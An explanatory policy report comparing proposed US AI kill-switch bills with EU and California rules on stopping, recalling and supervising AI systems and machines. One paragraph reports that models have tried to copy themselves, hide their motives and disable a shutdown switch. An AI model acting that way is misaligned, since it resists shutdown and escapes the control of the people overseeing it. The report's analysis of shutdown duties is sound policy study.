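The bill applies to a company only if it operates a covered model or a system that contains one, offers the model to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A covered model is one developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

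The clinic's vendor would be far too small. With 10,000 tablets, it would have to earn $50,000 a year from each one. But if its assistant relied on a large company's hosted model, an order to that company could still stop the assistant.

A company that only publishes weights for download would probably not be covered either. It does not operate other people's copies, and a downloadable file is not much like a hosted service, although DHS might argue that a download is a "similar mechanism". Lieu seems to have had hosted models in mind. He says the bill is urgent because advanced closed-weight models, whose makers do not release the weights, are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

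The wording is less clear for a company that earns $500 million from a hosted model and also publishes its weights. The company would need the ability to shut down "such technology", which could mean its own service or every copy of the model. If it means the service, the company can comply while downloaded copies keep running. If it means every copy, the company could not lawfully release the weights unless it had some way to stop copies afterwards, such as chips that need a licence. A court would probably choose the first reading, because such a brief phrase is weak support for a ban on publishing weights.

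The same ambiguity affects air-gapped systems. The bill would probably cover Google because of its hosted Gemini models, but Google could not send commands to an air-gapped copy. It could only ask the customer's administrators to stop the copy, and DHS could send someone to check. Anthropic cannot shut down Claude Gov either, and the bill contains no exception for military systems. Under the broader reading, Anthropic would have to build a shutdown switch, which the Pentagon treated as a reason not to trust the company.

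Most models small enough to run on a phone probably cost well under $100 million in computing power. But developers often train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, and the bill does not specify whether the larger model's computing power counts toward the small model's cost.

Even if the law covered a vendor with 10,000 tablets, the vendor might be unable to confirm that it had carried out an order, because the 300 tablets that never connect could not acknowledge it. With a 72-hour lease, the vendor could report after three days that every tablet with a working lease checker had stopped. The bill doesn't limit how long a stop can take, so DHS would have to decide whether three days was fast enough.

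DHS would also have to revise the definitions of covered companies and models every year. Among other factors, it would have to consider how companies make their models' weights available, so it could later try to include companies that publish their weights. That might discourage future releases or lead companies to add technical limits, but it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

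### Where the US bills stand

On 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though he would be in a stronger position because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and take control of the House in January.

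Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has separately proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the US to include a kill switch. The company would decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected that idea because it would cause further delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

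Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, also a House bill, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks without constant supervision. It aims to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents on their own networks (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). This could work on a copy that its maker cannot reach, because the network's owner can disconnect the machine, but it would not help if the owner wanted the agent to keep running.

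In mid-September, senators of both parties told the Associated Press that they did not expect AI legislation to move soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The UK government has rejected a kill-switch proposal, but the country's cyber agency published advice in August on shutting down AI agents in an emergency.

### The case for a shutdown duty, and the objections

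Supporters argue that companies should know before an emergency whether they can stop their own models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) notes that no rule currently requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. It cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He expects developers with good controls to win customers in riskier fields.

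Some evidence suggests that organisations neglect this kind of preparation. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports on a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company. The survey found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. However, the survey concerns organisations that use agents, and a duty on a few large developers would not by itself give those users a tested procedure.

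One objection is that a company cannot stop everything. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, so someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly notes that powerful systems run across many computers and cannot be shut off at a single point. This is less serious for a hosted model, because the host controls those computers and can practise stopping them together. Wilson's objection is much harder to answer for open weights, since nobody has a list of the copies.

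A model might also create copies itself. Semafor reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. If a copy reached a stranger's server, the developer would have no more control over it than over a downloaded model. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by treating a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident, so an order could come before the copy spread if someone noticed the access in time.

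Opponents also worry about the damage a successful shutdown could do. Paul asked in the Senate, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" Under the House bill they almost certainly would not, because of the revenue threshold. But his concern is reasonable, since a prescription tool built on a large company's model fails when that model stops. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight, and that overly aggressive use or unclear standards could cause economic harm.

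A shutdown order could therefore harm customers without removing the danger. Clinics that use the hosted model would lose access immediately, while anyone with a stolen or downloaded copy could keep using it. If companies expect such orders, some will probably choose models they can run themselves, which would put more copies out of the government's reach. The bill's provision for backups and earlier versions is valuable partly because it makes that choice less attractive.

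These objections are good reasons to require milder measures and regular tests, but weaker reasons to have no shutdown duty, because the most capable closed models run on servers that their makers or cloud companies can switch off.

### Stop buttons and recalls under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. In the clinic, a nurse could press the button during a storm, because the law does not require the command to come from elsewhere.

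Under Article 20, a maker that discovers that its high-risk system does not comply with the law must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations using it where applicable. The Act defines a recall as a measure *aiming* to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. The maker of the dosing assistant could update connected tablets and telephone the clinics whose tablets are offline. Failing to reach one tablet would not automatically break the law, but simply waiting for it to reconnect would be hard to defend.

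The Act also requires makers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs, but only to the extent that they control them. Users have a matching duty for the logs they control. A clinic with an offline model could therefore keep its own logs.

Software that suggests doses is likely to count as high-risk because EU law treats most such software as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties applied to uses such as recruitment from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

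Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, including one with open weights. Such an order can stop the provider from offering the model in the EU, but copies already downloaded would remain, as they did with Gemma.

### Machines that must not run unsupervised

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is much stricter about lost supervision. It covers autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles, but not ordinary cars. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine at a distance and start it, stop it or bring it to a safe position. The supervisor must also be able to see its working area, directly or through equipment such as cameras. The machine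 must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

Under this fail-closed rule, a driverless tractor should stop when its supervisor can no longer receive its signals, even if its software is working. The regulation also requires machines that a person drives by remote control to stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time. Stopping usually does little harm in a field or warehouse, so lawmakers could reasonably accept more interruptions there than in a clinic.

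The rule does not require a connection to the manufacturer. A tractor could comply without internet access if its supervisor were a farmer at the edge of the field using a private radio link. The clinic could use the same arrangement for a model on a back-room computer, with a trained staff member able to stop it over the local Wi-Fi.

### Updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected hardware and software to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. Where applicable, a product must install these updates automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The Act also requires products to protect their essential functions after a security incident, which gives manufacturers a reason to design a degraded mode.

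None of this forces a disconnected product to stop, and its owner can choose to keep running an old version. The duty also concerns security flaws, so a secure model that miscalculates a dose would not trigger it. The Act probably would not cover the clinic's assistant anyway, because it exempts products covered by the EU's medical device rules. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

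### Staying in contact with driverless cars

California requires companies that test cars without a driver to have a communication link between the car and a remote operator. The link must transmit the car's location and status, and let the operator talk to passengers if something goes wrong. Companies must also explain how they will monitor the link.

Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, an emergency official can also command a whole fleet by sending the company a geofencing message, which marks an area on a map. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. During the San Francisco blackout, such a message could have kept more robotaxis away from the substation fire, if the cars had been able to move without waiting for confirmation.

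Neither rule requires a car to halt as soon as it loses contact, which could leave it in the middle of a junction. California allows only the most automated cars to operate without a driver, and these must instead be able to reach a reasonably safe stop by themselves. But a car that has lost its link cannot receive a geofencing message, so it might drive into the area officials are trying to clear.

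| Law | Who is bound | What must be possible remotely | What happens out of contact | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Companies that earn at least $500 million from a very large model offered through an interface or hosted service | Stopping inference, ending access and shutting down the model | The bill sets no rule | In a House committee in late November |
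| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Sellers of advanced AI models | An emergency shutdown, under the company's control | Kennedy's public summary gives no rule | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate; House bill introduced |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users | No remote switch required; makers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall faulty systems | The user can still stop the system on site | Law since 2024; postponement of high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 proposed in November 2025 |
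| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of autonomous mobile machines | Supervising, starting and stopping the machine, or moving it to safety | The machine must not operate without its supervisory function | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products, with exemptions such as medical devices | Delivering security updates | The old version may keep running | Reporting duties apply; most others start on 11 December 2027 |
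| California's driverless-car rules | Companies that run cars without a driver | Contact with the car, and directing the fleet away from an area within two minutes | The car must reach a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue | In force |
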